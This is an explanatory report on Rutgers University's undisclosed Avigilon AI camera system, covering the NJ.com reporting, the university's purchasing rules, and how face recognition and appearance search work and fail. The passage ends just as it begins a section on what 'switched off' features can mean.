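# The AI surveillance system at Rutgers University

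## What NJ.com reported about Rutgers' cameras

Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey, has thousands of security cameras on its campuses. Since 2023 it has been buying cameras and software from Avigilon, a Motorola Solutions company. The news site NJ.com reported on the purchases on October 13, 2026. According to a letter by State Assemblyman Brian Bergen, NJ.com found that the system can recognize faces, read license plates and track people across campus, that Rutgers had spent at least $1.5 million on it, and that the university had tested the face recognition without ever telling students, faculty or staff about the system.

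### Rutgers, its police and its older cameras

Rutgers is about the size of a small city. The university's *Rutgers, By the Numbers* lists 46,934 students in New Brunswick, 11,667 in Newark, 5,822 in Camden and 7,073 in Rutgers Health, the medical division. About 27,000 more people teach or work there. The university has more than 980 buildings, and its residence halls have over 18,000 beds, enough for about one student in four. Because those students live on campus, campus cameras are also cameras at their home.

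Rutgers has its own police department, which operates around the clock from headquarters in New Brunswick, Newark and Camden. A recruitment notice on PublicSafetyApp lists 180 sworn officers, who can make arrests and carry firearms, and more than 250 civilian employees (another listing on the same site gives 170 officers). Kenneth B. Cop signs *Internal Affairs Statistics* (2026) as both chief of police and vice president of public safety. The office in charge of the cameras, Identity and Access Management, also reports to the public safety division. Because the camera operator and the police work under the same official, an officer can use the system without anything leaving the university, whereas at many institutions the operator has to hand footage over to a police department.

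Rutgers has had cameras in its dormitories for at least twenty years. In May 2006, the university was about to install nearly 700 more at its New Brunswick–Piscataway campus, according to Campus Safety's *Rutgers Scheduled for $2.5 M In Security Upgrades* (2006). It planned to put them at all 146 dormitories over one summer, adding to about 100 cameras already at some dorms and parking lots. Staff would watch the footage from a new public safety building. The project would cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $4 million in today's money. Rutgers also planned to post signs telling students, faculty, staff and visitors that it was monitoring them.

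In 2006, anyone who walked past a new camera could see it and read the sign. After a software upgrade, the camera looks the same and a "video monitoring" sign is still accurate, but passers-by can no longer learn much from the sign about what happens to the footage.

Rutgers University's *Security Technologies* (2019), a three-page policy that the university revised in February 2020, is the fullest public statement of what the cameras are for. It gives their purposes as deterring crime, making people safer, protecting property and helping the police. The policy commits Rutgers to state-of-the-art technology "while preserving reasonable expectations of privacy", but does not define that phrase. The cameras record on and off campus, and investigators use the recordings during and after incidents. Someone may watch the footage live, but the university does not promise that anyone will. Rutgers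 keeps recordings for at least thirty days, with no upper limit, and releases information from them only when the law "or comparable authority" requires it.

The 2020 text has no clause on face recognition, license plates or searching for people by their appearance. That is unsurprising, since Rutgers wrote it three years before its first Avigilon order. The wording is so loose that an official could interpret "state-of-the-art technologies" to include the new software without changing the text, while a student could read the whole document without suspecting that such software was coming.

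### The report of October 13

This account of NJ.com's article relies on anntomokorosen, a Substack newsletter that reprinted Bergen's letter and several passages from the article. The newsletter also makes unrelated accusations about Rutgers and vaccines. The letter and the passages do not carry equal weight. The $1.5 million, the face recognition, the test and the lack of notice come from Bergen's summary, while the purchase history, the students' remarks and the comments of a civil liberties lawyer come from NJ.com's own text.

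Bergen, a Republican, wrote the letter with a political purpose. On October 19 Governor Mikie Sherrill had announced $500,000 in state money for Rutgers to run a research center on social media and young people, and Bergen wanted the state to withhold the grant until the university explained itself. That purpose is a reason to be careful with the letter's adjectives, but less of a reason to doubt its basic facts, since Bergen was describing a week-old article that any recipient could look up. The letter and the passages from NJ.com agree where they overlap, on the vendor and on one student's words.

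NJ.com reported that the spending started with a "demonstration" order of roughly $49,000 in 2023 and rose sharply in 2026. More important for the system's reach, the software works with cameras from other manufacturers, so Rutgers can give an old camera new abilities by sending its picture to the software instead of replacing it. NJ.com wrote that the capabilities "can be applied to the thousands of existing cameras across campus." A count of new Avigilon cameras would therefore badly understate what the system could cover. Rutgers may not have connected every old camera yet, since NJ.com described only a possibility and the purchase records refer to an "upgrade project" in phases over several years.

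Dillon Reisman, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, told NJ.com that "there can be severe surveillance creep" when universities buy such tools. Surveillance creep, more often called function creep, is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one it was bought for. Reisman's point was that software bought for better video storage may come with advanced features, whether or not the university plans to use them. NJ.com also noted that Motorola Solutions is a major supplier of license plate readers to police, and that civil liberties advocates fear campus systems could feed data to outside agencies, including the federal government.

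Rutgers' position comes second-hand. Bergen writes that the university "admits" (Bergen's word) it tested the face recognition. Chris Sergio, a junior in New Brunswick, paraphrased the university's position to NJ.com as, "we have access to features that we won't use". If the paraphrase is fair, Rutgers and its critics agree on most of the facts. Rutgers has the features, has tried at least one of them, and says it does not intend to use them. They disagree about whether anyone should rely on a statement of intent from an institution that had not mentioned the features until a reporter asked.

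Sergio refused, replying, "Why should I trust you?", a question that Bergen's letter repeats. The student objected to what looked like an effort to hide the system, not to AI that makes people safer, and compared the system to a social contract that students had never signed. Advance notice might have partly met that objection.

A third-year computer science student who spoke to NJ.com anonymously was worried about the data. The student argued that none of the measurements the system extracts belong to Rutgers, and that they will sit on servers, pass to outside vendors and stay exposed to breaches and "governmental abuse" for as long as they exist. In the quoted remarks, the student didn't tie these predictions to a particular contract or server. The university's policy restricts the release of information from the cameras, which counts against the student's forecast, but it sets only a minimum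 time for keeping recordings, so data could in principle be kept for a long time.

An administrator with twenty years at Rutgers shared the students' unease and called the system "creepy", according to Bergen, who quotes only that word. These are the views of three people whom a reporter found and chose to quote. They show that some people at Rutgers were surprised and upset, but not how many.

### What the software does with a picture

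"System" here covers two kinds of software. A video management system records, stores, displays and searches video from many cameras. An officer who wants to see a parking lot at 11 p.m. last Tuesday can use it to find the right camera and time, but has to watch the footage unless other software is installed.

Video analytics software detects and labels people, vehicles and events in video, so an officer can search for every red car between 10 and 12 or get an alert when someone climbs a fence. Times of San Diego's *Is SDSU watching?* (2026) reports that Avigilon lists face and license plate recognition, intrusion detection, behavior analysis, crowd density and audio detection among the features of its AI cameras. San Diego State University upgraded more than 1,300 cameras, and its student newspaper, The Daily Aztec, found that the system can detect unusual events by learning how and where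 people usually walk, and can search the cameras for people with given physical characteristics.

Buyers often get both kinds in one product. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) pointed out that version 7 of Avigilon Control Center, a video management system that New York school districts were buying with state money, includes face recognition. A purchasing record for "video software" can therefore cover a face recognition tool without mentioning it.

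Face recognition software turns the image of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. Developers train the software to do this using many examples of faces. Reisman described that process in WBGO's *Newark schools to get more than 7000 A-I surveillance cameras this summer* (2024), a radio station's report on a $12 million school project in Newark, where Rutgers has a campus.

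Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this simplified example uses three. A police department enrolls a photograph of a woman named Ana, which means that it stores the photograph's embedding, (0.8, 0.6, 0), for later comparison. Later, a camera at a door films Ana's face, and the software computes the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). The software then multiplies the two embeddings position by position and adds the results to get a similarity score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. For lists scaled like these, a score of 1 means that the lists are identical.

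Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Suppose three more faces pass the door that day. Cara, who looks rather like Ana, has an embedding of (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Ana passes again, now in a hat and looking down, with an embedding of (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Ben, who looks nothing like Ana, has an embedding of (0.6, 0, 0.8). The same sum gives each face a score against Ana's photograph, and the threshold determines which ones the software reports as matches.

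| Face at the door | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, facing the camera | 0.96 | match | match | match |
| Cara | 0.86 | no match | false match | false match |
| Ana in a hat, looking down | 0.77 | miss | miss | match |
| Ben | 0.48 | no match | no match | no match |

A false match occurs when the software matches two different people, such as when it reports Cara as Ana. A miss occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. No threshold in this example avoids both errors, because Cara in good light looks more like the photograph than Ana does in a hat. If an operator raises the threshold to protect Cara, the software will miss Ana, but lowering it to catch Ana will eventually lead the operator to stop Cara.

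Engineers report the two errors as rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly labels a match. At a threshold of 0.80, it is one in two here, since Cara matched and Ben did not. The miss rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the software fails to match, also one in two. Good commercial software does far better on clear photographs, but the rates apply to each comparison, and a campus produces many. If Rutgers stored ten faces to search for and every student in New Brunswick walked past one camera once, the software would make about 469,000 comparisons. Even a false match rate of one in 100,000 would then produce about five false matches.

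### Capability, test and collection

Using these terms, we can separate three claims about Rutgers that are easily confused. The first is that the system can recognize faces. Bergen takes this from NJ.com, and it fits what the NYCLU and Times of San Diego found about Avigilon's products, so there is little reason to doubt it. However, such a capability may go unused for years. The software cannot recognize anyone until someone turns the function on and enrolls at least one face.

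The second claim, that Rutgers tested the function, depends on Bergen's summary of the article. It is still credible because, according to that summary, the university itself admitted it, and institutions seldom admit to embarrassing things that did not happen. What the test involved is a separate and important question.

In the third claim, Bergen accuses Rutgers of "secretly collecting the faces of its own students", many of whom are only 17 or 18. The wording is Bergen's own, and neither the letter's summary of the NJ.com article nor the passages anntomokorosen quotes from it contain such a finding. Whether the accusation is true depends partly on what "collecting" means.

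Rutgers has collected students' faces for at least two decades in the loosest sense, because every security camera records them. Nobody would call that secret in a dormitory with a sign by the door. In the strictest sense, collecting faces would mean building a database of face embeddings under students' names. This would not have been hard, since Rutgers already has students' ID card photos, but nothing in the letter or the quoted passages indicates that it did so.

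To check whether a passing face belongs to an enrolled person, the software first has to compute an embedding for that face. It therefore does this for everyone who passes, though it may delete the embedding a moment later. If Rutgers enrolled five staff members who had agreed to take part and then ran the test on a camera in a busy student center, the software would have measured the faces of hundreds of students who had not agreed, whereas in a closed office it would have measured only the five.

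*Powerful AI is making facial recognition better at identifying you* (Asari, 2026) describes a similar difference in how two sports venues ordinarily use face recognition. Citizens Bank Park in Philadelphia offers it to visitors as an optional way to get in without a ticket. Madison Square Garden in New York uses it for surveillance, so ticket holders there should expect to be scanned.

Bergen may therefore be right in the middle sense, but the letter does not establish it. To settle the question, Rutgers would have to disclose which cameras it used for the test, whose photographs it had enrolled, and whether the software kept the embeddings of everyone else who walked by.

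## How Rutgers bought the system

Rutgers bought the system over about three years, starting in 2023 with a $49,000 "demonstration" order that was small enough for one department to approve. It made smaller purchases in 2024 and 2025 before spending jumped in 2026. New Avigilon cameras were due to go up in fall 2026. NJ.com worked out this sequence from procurement records, and anntomokorosen reprinted it.

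Unless Rutgers placed dozens of those smaller orders, most of the $1.5 million in Bergen's letter dates from 2026. As of 2025, the university's Avigilon spending consisted of a trial and some minor purchases.

### Who can approve a purchase

New Jersey law gives Rutgers more freedom in purchasing than it gives the state colleges. The statute, reprinted in Justia's *Authority and responsibility of board of governors* (2023), lets the university's governing board "purchase all lands, buildings, equipment, materials and supplies" and sets no sum above which the board must seek bids for equipment. The State College Contracts Law, summarized in Ramapo College's *The Role of the Board (Statute)*, requires the state colleges to award supply contracts to the lowest responsible bidder whose offer best serves the college.

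New Jersey's auditor, the Office of the State Comptroller, objected to Rutgers' exemption from that law. Its *Follow-Up Report F-08* (2013) repeated an earlier recommendation that Rutgers follow state bidding rules. Rutgers refused, arguing that the rules would cause delay and might raise prices. For example, it had negotiated a 60 percent discount on office supplies, compared with 45 percent under the state's contract. The Comptroller replied that bidding also protects against favoritism and corruption.

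Rutgers therefore sets most of the limits on its own camera purchases. According to Rutgers University's *Procurement and Payment Policy* (2023), the Board of Governors has delegated its buying power to the president, who has delegated it to the chief financial officer, who relies on a central procurement office. Departments may buy on their own below $50,000. The table combines that policy with the step-by-step rules in Rutgers University's *3.0 Sourcing* (2026).

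| Size of purchase | How Rutgers picks the supplier | Approval and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | One quote | The department decides |
| $50,000 to $249,999 | Quotes from at least two suppliers | The procurement office may help but need not |
| $250,000 or more | Formal bid | The procurement office runs the bid |
| $1 million to $10 million, with a formal bid | Formal bid | The Board receives a report |
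| Over $10 million, with a formal bid | Formal bid | The Board votes |
| $1 million to just under $5 million, without bids | One proposal and a written justification | The chief financial officer approves, and the Board receives a report |
| $5 million or more, without bids | One proposal and a written justification | The Board votes |

A department can ask for a waiver to skip the bidding. Rutgers accepts several grounds, including a pilot project, proprietary hardware or software, and "standardization", which means continuity with equipment the university already has. A department could buy a few cameras as a pilot, then argue that the next few hundred should match them. Each request might be reasonable, but no competitor would get to bid. There is no public evidence that Rutgers used a waiver for Avigilon, though the word "demonstration" fits a pilot.

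Another exception, which Rutgers calls a "generational" waiver, covers long-term investments in systems or equipment already in the annual budget. These need no Board vote, whatever the price. A multi-year camera upgrade could plausibly qualify.

Rutgers University had much tighter limits in a version of the policy from before April 2018, which generally required three written quotes for purchases between $5,001 and $49,999, formal competition for purchases of $50,000 or more, and Board approval for unbid purchases of $1 million or more. Under those rules, the demonstration order would normally have needed three quotes, and an unbid $1.5 million purchase would have gone to the Board. Rutgers had relaxed all of these limits by June 2023, and it placed the first Avigilon order that year.

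### Buying on someone else's contract

Rutgers may not have needed a bid or a waiver. It tells departments to look first for a supplier inside the university, then for one with an existing university contract, and then on the open market. University contracts include cooperative contracts, which let many public bodies buy on terms that one of them has negotiated.

Typically, a lead agency advertises for bids, chooses a supplier and fixes the prices or discounts. Other members of the group can then order on the same terms. A Rutgers department would get a quote, check it against the contract and issue a purchase order. The table's requirements for quotes and bids apply only if no existing contract meets the need. New Jersey's school boards association has one such contract. Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools’ $17.5 million AI camera project delayed* (2024) notes that Millennium Communications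 Group, which is cabling Newark's schools for cameras, can use it to supply districts throughout the state.

Cooperative buying saves months of work, and a large group can often get a better price than one member could. However, vendors compete before anyone has proposed a particular project, so the bidding cannot bring out objections to that project. Cooperative buying may also leave fewer records at Rutgers. The university's rules on reporting to the Board cover formal bids, waivers and emergencies, but do not mention orders placed under existing contracts. Read literally, they would allow a $1 million camera order without a new bid or a report to the Board. Neither Bergen's letter nor the reprinted passages from NJ.com show which purchasing method Rutgers used.

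### Whether Rutgers split the project

An order of about $49,000 looks suspicious because it is just under the $50,000 limit. Rutgers forbids departments from splitting a purchase to avoid the stricter rules for larger ones, and the phrase "upgrade project" in the records suggests that the orders belonged together.

If Rutgers had spent the entire $1.5 million as one purchase on the open market, it would have needed either a formal bid or a waiver approved by the chief financial officer. The Board would have received a report either way but would not have voted, because it votes only on purchases of at least $5 million without bids or more than $10 million with them. Splitting the project therefore cannot have avoided a Board vote, unless the true total is several times what NJ.com found.

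Rutgers could still have avoided a formal bid or the report by splitting the remaining $1.45 million or so into smaller orders. Keeping every order under $250,000 would have taken at least six orders, and keeping every order under $50,000 would have taken about thirty. The reprinted passages do not give the sizes of the 2026 orders, which would show whether Rutgers did either.

Separate orders can also have innocent explanations. A university may pay for a long project from several annual budgets. Under its security technologies policy, Rutgers University generally makes each department pay for the cameras in its own buildings, after consulting the public safety division. Ten departments each buying $45,000 of cameras would look much the same in a spreadsheet as one project split into ten orders.

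The Comptroller's auditors faced this problem in 2013. They examined 73 "quick orders", purchases of up to $5,000 that a department could at the time send directly to a supplier, and judged that 43 were parts of larger purchases. Rutgers agreed on only 11 and attributed most of those to user error. In one disputed case, a department had placed three orders for police uniforms on the same day, for a total of $6,417. Rutgers said that the supplier required a separate order for each officer. The audit shows that some Rutgers departments did split purchases, though for much smaller sums and more than a decade before the Avigilon project.

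So far, there is no evidence that Rutgers split the camera project to stay below a limit. The first order's price is a reason to look, but if the department used a cooperative contract, it would have had little to gain by splitting its orders.

### How the spending came to light

Rutgers' policy requires it to keep records of why it chose each supplier and buying method. Those records fall under New Jersey's Open Public Records Act, which lets the public request government documents. Correspondence published in MuckRock's *Syracuse Schedule FOIAs (Rutgers University)* shows that a 2017 request to Rutgers went through a records custodian in the ethics and compliance office and an online portal.

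The Act lets an agency withhold security information about a building if its release would endanger the building or the people inside. An agency can also withhold surveillance techniques whose disclosure would put people, property, data or software at risk, as well as trade secrets and technical details that would weaken a computer network if disclosed. In *Gilleran v. Township of Bloomfield* (2016), the New Jersey Supreme Court let a town use the security exemptions to withhold footage from a camera at its town hall, partly because footage reveals what the camera can and cannot capture.

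On that reasoning, Rutgers could probably refuse to release a map of its cameras or the layout of its video network. It would have a much weaker case for withholding a supplier's name, a date or a price. A list of the enabled analytics features falls in between, because Rutgers could call it a surveillance technique, while a requester could reply that knowing whether face recognition is on does not help anyone avoid a particular camera.

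It is hard to tell what a system can do from prices alone. At San Diego State, The Daily Aztec learned more from an Avigilon proposal it obtained through a records request. The proposal listed the university's "desired capabilities", with AI to detect unusual events or behavior at the top. Itemized orders can be nearly as informative. A specification for an Avigilon system elsewhere, posted on the public contract listing service BidNet Direct, includes "ACC 7 enterprise licensing". ACC 7 is version 7 of Avigilon Control Center, the product that the NYCLU found to include face recognition.

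The vendor risk assessment would also be useful. Before signing a contract with an outside company that will handle university data, Rutgers has the company disclose how it manages and stores that data, and the university's technology office reviews the answers. If Avigilon or a reseller completed this form, the answers could address the anonymous computer science student's fears about servers and outside vendors, although Rutgers might redact parts of them for security reasons.

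The Act gave students a right to see the orders on request, but a student who had never heard of Avigilon had no reason to ask.

### Newark's public vote

The Newark school district bought an Avigilon system through a public process. New Jersey school districts must generally advertise for bids on large contracts, and Newark's elected board must approve the award. WBGO's *Newark public schools may upgrade security system with artificial intelligence* (2023) described the plan and the privacy objections to it about a year before the board voted.

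The Newark school district first asked for bids in September 2023, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public School awards $12M contract for new AI camera system*. The bidders lacked a state license for alarm or locksmith work, so the district revised its specifications and asked for bids again in April 2024. In May the board approved a contract of up to $12 million with Turn-Key Technologies for 7,700 cameras, about one for every five students. One member abstained and the rest voted yes.

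Residents could learn the price, the supplier and the main capabilities, including face and license plate recognition, before installation began. The business administrator, Valerie Wilson, also promised publicly that city police would not have access, so residents could hold the district to that.

The public vote gave people in Newark a chance to object, but it did not guarantee them a full answer or much time to consider the plan. Wilson called the vote "time-sensitive" because the district wanted the cameras in place by August 31, before the new school year. When a board member asked what kind of vaping sensors the district would install, Wilson cited security and deferred the answer to a private committee meeting.

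### What $1.5 million could buy

Newark's contract also helps show how large the Rutgers project might be. The table shows the cost per camera, based on reported totals, and how many cameras $1.5 million would buy at each rate.

| Project | Reported total | Cameras | Cost per camera | Cameras for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego State | $1.3 million | 1,300 | $1,000 | 1,500 |
| Newark schools, without cabling | $12 million | 7,700 | $1,560 | 960 |
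| Newark schools, with cabling | $17.5 million | 7,700 | $2,270 | 660 |
| MIT | $3 million | 500 | $6,000 | 250 |

These figures are rough because the totals cover different things. San Diego State replaced its older cameras but only updated the software on newer ones, which lowers the average. In 10News' *What to know about AI-enabled security cameras at SDSU*, the university described the work as a regular upgrade paid for from maintenance reserves, which suggests that much of the wiring was already in place.

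Newark's $12 million covered cameras, servers and storage. The board approved a separate contract of up to $10 million for cabling, and the district later projected a combined cost of $17.5 million, NJ Spotlight News reported. Many of the schools are old, some dating from the early 1900s, and needed work such as asbestos removal.

The highest rate comes from *Amid security concerns, MIT to spend over $3 million* (2026), an investigation by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. MIT was adding cameras, some outdoors and some with a 360-degree view. A passage from the article, quoted in SoylentNews' *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance*, also mentions new wiring and infrastructure. The cameras also come from a different manufacturer, Hanwha.

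Rutgers' own 2006 project was closer to MIT's cost per camera. Its $2.5 million budget for nearly 700 cameras comes to about $5,700 each in today's money, though the budget also covered upgrades to dormitory doors, according to Campus Safety.

At the rates in the table, the $49,000 demonstration would have paid for 8 to 49 cameras, enough for a building or two, and the full $1.5 million would have paid for 250 to 1,500. Rutgers might get more for its money by using its in-house service, which it advertises as installing and monitoring security systems at about a third of the usual industry price. The saving would apply mainly to labor, because Rutgers would still have to buy the cameras.

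Connecting existing cameras to the system is also cheaper than adding new ones. Another specification on BidNet Direct lists Avigilon software licenses priced per camera channel, meaning one video feed, so a buyer can pay to connect a camera it already owns. If a license and a share of a server cost $500 per camera (a figure chosen only for illustration), $1.5 million would connect 3,000 existing cameras.

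## How the software finds and follows people

The new software at Rutgers detects each person in the video from connected cameras and stores a description of that person. An operator can later search the descriptions from many cameras at once. Connecting a camera to the software does not change how it films.

### One walk past three cameras

Suppose a student named Dev leaves a library at 9:00 p.m. in a red jacket, walks through a student center and waits at a bus stop. A camera covers each place.

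The library camera films Dev first. If it is a newer Avigilon model with built-in analytics, a processor inside the camera picks out the moving shape, classifies it as a person and draws a rectangle around it, called a bounding box. An older camera sends only plain video, so a server must do this instead.

The video travels over the university's network to a recorder, a server with large disks. Another program there computes an embedding of the figure in the box and stores it with the time and the camera's name. In a 2020 data sheet for Control Center 7, Avigilon requires this program to run on the same computer as the recording software, with a graphics processor to speed up the calculations. The program has to compute an embedding for everyone who passes, because an operator might later want to find any of them.

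Control Center and its successor, Unity Video, store recordings on the customer's own servers. Avigilon also sells Alta Video, a cloud service. The difference matters to anyone worried about recordings being kept on outside servers, but neither Bergen's letter nor the reprinted passages from NJ.com name the product that Rutgers bought.

The next morning, someone reports a laptop missing from the library. Avigilon (2017) explains the search in its manual for an older version, Control Center 6. The operator plays back the video from the library door, finds Dev, clicks on the box and asks for appearances before or after that moment. The software returns small pictures of people from every camera that has the feature, with the most similar first. By default it leaves out anyone below 75 percent confidence, but the operator can change this level with a slider.

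Avigilon warns in the manual that the results may include other people in similar clothing, so the operator watches the clips and stars the ones that show Dev. The software then uses the starred pictures as extra references for a new search. After a few rounds, the operator can export the starred clips as a record of where Dev went. In that version of the software, a single search could cover at most one day.

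An operator without a picture can search by description. Control Center 7 accepts clothing color, hair color, gender and age group. Alta Video can also look for a person who dropped or picked up a bag, according to Avigilon's *Search by appearance* (2025). An Alta operator can turn any search into a standing rule that sends an alert when a camera films a new match, so the operator can watch for a person as well as search past footage.

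These functions need different hardware and licenses. The table combines information from the Control Center 7 data sheet and a later Avigilon data sheet for its recorders.

| Function | Where the analysis runs | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting people and vehicles | In newer cameras, or on a server for older ones | Any edition, if the camera does the work |
| Flagging unusual activity | In the camera | Any edition |
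| Appearance search | On a server | Enterprise edition |
| Face recognition | On a server | Enterprise edition and a separate license |
| Plate reading | On a server | Enterprise edition and a separate license |
| Detecting a visible gun | On a recorder with AI hardware | A separate license |

According to Avigilon's product page, the Standard edition supports up to 75 cameras per site, while Enterprise supports more than 10,000. A university that wants thousands of cameras in one system therefore needs Enterprise. That edition includes appearance search, whether or not anyone at the university asked for it, but someone has to order face recognition.

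### What an old camera can contribute

Most camera manufacturers follow ONVIF, an industry standard for how cameras send video to other equipment, and every edition of Unity Video accepts ONVIF cameras. Avigilon (2026) advertises a recorder that adds appearance search, face recognition and plate recognition to a customer's existing cameras, including those without built-in analytics.

Avigilon also sells a separate server, the AI Appliance, for customers who want to keep their recorders. According to its data sheet, different models can analyze video from up to 80 or 160 older cameras, and they support encoders, which convert an analog camera's signal into digital video. In principle, even the dormitory cameras that Rutgers planned in 2006 could send video to the system, if any are still running.

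The larger version of the recorder in Avigilon's 2026 fact sheet can run appearance search on up to 200 cameras, face recognition on up to 70, and gun detection on up to 29. If Rutgers connected 3,000 old cameras, it would need 15 of these recorders for appearance search and 43 for face recognition. The extra recorders would show up in purchase records.

Picture quality is another limit, and no server can fix it. Suppose an old camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a lobby 60 feet across. Each foot of the lobby gets about 11 pixels, so Dev's face is about 5 pixels wide and Dev's shoulders about 16. That may be enough to pick out a red jacket, but it is far too few to recognize a face. A picture 1,920 pixels wide would triple those numbers, which is still not many pixels for a face. New cameras have limits too. The ones MIT is installing can classify people by clothing color, gender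 and age up to 35 feet away, according to a passage from The Tech that SoylentNews quoted.

The camera's angle also matters. A camera high on a wall may film mostly hair and shoulders, while one facing a doorway gets a front view of everybody who enters. The functions can extend to thousands of cameras, as NJ.com reported, but they would work much better on some than on others. The best pictures would probably come from entrances, including those of dormitories.

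### Ranking people by appearance

Appearance search is a commercial form of what researchers call person re-identification. The survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025) defines this task as finding images of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap.

The embedding of a whole figure works like a face embedding, but reflects clothing, build, hair and anything the person is carrying. Developers train the software on pictures of the same people from several cameras. Avigilon's version also uses the face, and the company's product flyer lists "face analytics" as part of the search. A university could therefore turn off the function called face recognition and still be comparing faces through appearance search.

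Avigilon shows operators a confidence percentage. Researchers commonly compute such scores with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The top line is the same sum as in the face example, where every list had a length of 1. Dividing by the two lengths makes scores comparable for lists of any length.

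Suppose Dev's embedding at the library door is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Another student, Eli, enters a dining hall in a similar red jacket and gets the embedding (6, 3, 2), which has a length of 7. Eli's score is (2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (3 × 7) = 20/21, or about 0.95. The software scores every other figure the same way and sorts the scores.

| Rank | Camera and time | Who it really is | Embedding | Score |
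|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dining hall, 9:06 | Eli, in a similar jacket | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 |
| 2 | Student center, 9:04 | Dev, from the side | (6, 2, 3) | 0.90 |
| 3 | Parking lot, 9:10 | Fay, a passer-by | (3, 2, 6) | 0.76 |
| 4 | Bus stop, 9:12 | Dev, with the jacket off | (1, 4, 8) | 0.67 |

The top result is the wrong person. If we treat the default confidence level as a score of 0.75, the operator also never sees the picture from the bus stop.

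To reconstruct a route, the operator sorts the accepted results by time. An operator who accepts the top two would conclude that Dev walked from the library through the student center to the dining hall. If a wallet disappeared from the dining hall at 9:07, Dev would be a suspect, and the picture that could clear Dev would be below the cutoff. The operator could catch the error from the times if the dining hall were a ten-minute walk from the student center. Otherwise, the operator would have to look closely at Eli to catch it.

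Starring Eli by mistake makes Dev harder to find, because the software then searches partly for Eli. If the software averages its reference pictures, after scaling each embedding to a length of 1, Dev's score at the bus stop drops from 0.67 to 0.61.

Tracing a person's route on camera does not reveal their name, but a door-card record can. Avigilon's Identity Search feature lets an operator start from a record of someone opening a door with a card, then look for that person on the cameras. Avigilon announced it in 2018 as a way to answer "who, what, where and when". It requires Avigilon's door-access system as well as its cameras, and nothing in the letter or the NJ.com passages indicates that Rutgers has both.

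### How often the search is right

Researchers usually report two measures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Dev's pictures are at ranks 2 and 4, so that search counts as a failure. Mean average precision is higher when all of the right person's pictures are near the top. In the search for Dev, one of the first two results is correct, as are two of the first four, so the precision is 50 percent at both points and the average precision is 50 percent. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over many searches.

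The best systems rarely fail under good conditions. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5 percent and a mean average precision of 92.5 percent on Market-1501, a standard test in which people keep the same clothes on. The results are much worse when people change clothes. On PRCC, a collection of pictures of 221 people in two outfits each, the same method's mean average precision was 46.2 percent, still the highest in the comparison. The method did far better on VC-Clothes, another test with changed clothes, with a rank-1 accuracy of 90.2 percent. However, the people in VC-Clothes are characters from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, according to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026).

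Accuracy drops similarly when the cameras are unfamiliar. *CityGuard* (2026) reports a test of three existing methods that were trained only on Market-1501 and then used to search MSMT17, a collection with different lighting, backgrounds and viewpoints. Their rank-1 accuracy was between 54.2 and 60.5 percent. Rutgers would be in a similar position, since it is buying software trained on footage from other people's cameras.

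A commercial product may well do better than that. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) describes two remedies: training on a much more varied collection of people, or starting from a general image model such as CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned pictures. A large vendor can afford both. Lighting can still mislead a system. In one example from *Thinking Before Matching*, a conventional system ranked the wrong person first because that person, who was on a bicycle, had a similar dark silhouette.

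Searches based on a written description are less reliable than the best picture searches. In *Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (2025), two established methods ranked the right person first in about 57 to 76 percent of searches, depending on the test and whether the system could ask follow-up questions to refine the description. Results would presumably be worse for a witness who remembers only a red jacket.

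None of these tests used Avigilon's software, and rank-1 accuracy is a strict measure for a tool whose operator looks through dozens of pictures. Most people also wear the same clothes all evening, which suits a search limited to one day. Avigilon's use of faces should help when someone takes off a jacket, if the camera gets a clear view of the face. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) notes that methods designed to handle changes of clothes can fail when pictures are blurry or low-resolution, as many from old cameras would be.

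However, 221 people is far fewer than the student body in New Brunswick, and a larger crowd contains more people who look like Dev. The research supports using appearance search to reduce hours of video to a few clips worth watching, but not treating a high score as proof that a particular student was in a particular place.

### Alerts about crowds

Some analytics send alerts without searching for a particular person. Binghamton University, a public university in New York State, runs its 1,635 cameras with software from Genetec, a Canadian competitor of Avigilon. The student newspaper Pipe Dream reported that the software alerts staff when a group reaches a certain size. Staff then look at the video and decide whether the gathering is "a permitted activity or needs to be addressed," as security official Dave Martin put it.

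Software of this kind counts the people in a camera's view and alerts staff when the total exceeds a limit they have set. Setting this limit involves the same kind of trade-off as setting a face recognition threshold. With a limit of 30 outside a lecture hall, staff will get an alert whenever a class lets out, but with a limit of 300, they will miss a fight with 50 onlookers.

A head count also doesn't show whether a gathering is a party or a protest. That worried Binghamton's chapter of the Young Democratic Socialists of America, which told Pipe Dream that students have a right to assemble without surveillance. The university had recently warned students against disruptive protests and camping on campus. Martin's remarks come from a Genetec case study, which is marketing material, and concern unplanned gatherings in general. Pipe Dream did not report that anyone had used an alert to break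 up a protest. Still, staff who check whether gatherings have permission will check protests too.

Avigilon's page comparing editions of Unity Video lists a similar feature, which alerts operators to unusual crowds or to any crowd above a size the customer sets. The alert doesn't identify anyone by itself, but if the system also has appearance search, an operator can click on a person in the crowd and see where that person came from.

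### What "switched off" can mean

Chris Sergio's paraphrase of Rutgers' position, that the university has features it won't use, could describe several very different arrangements.

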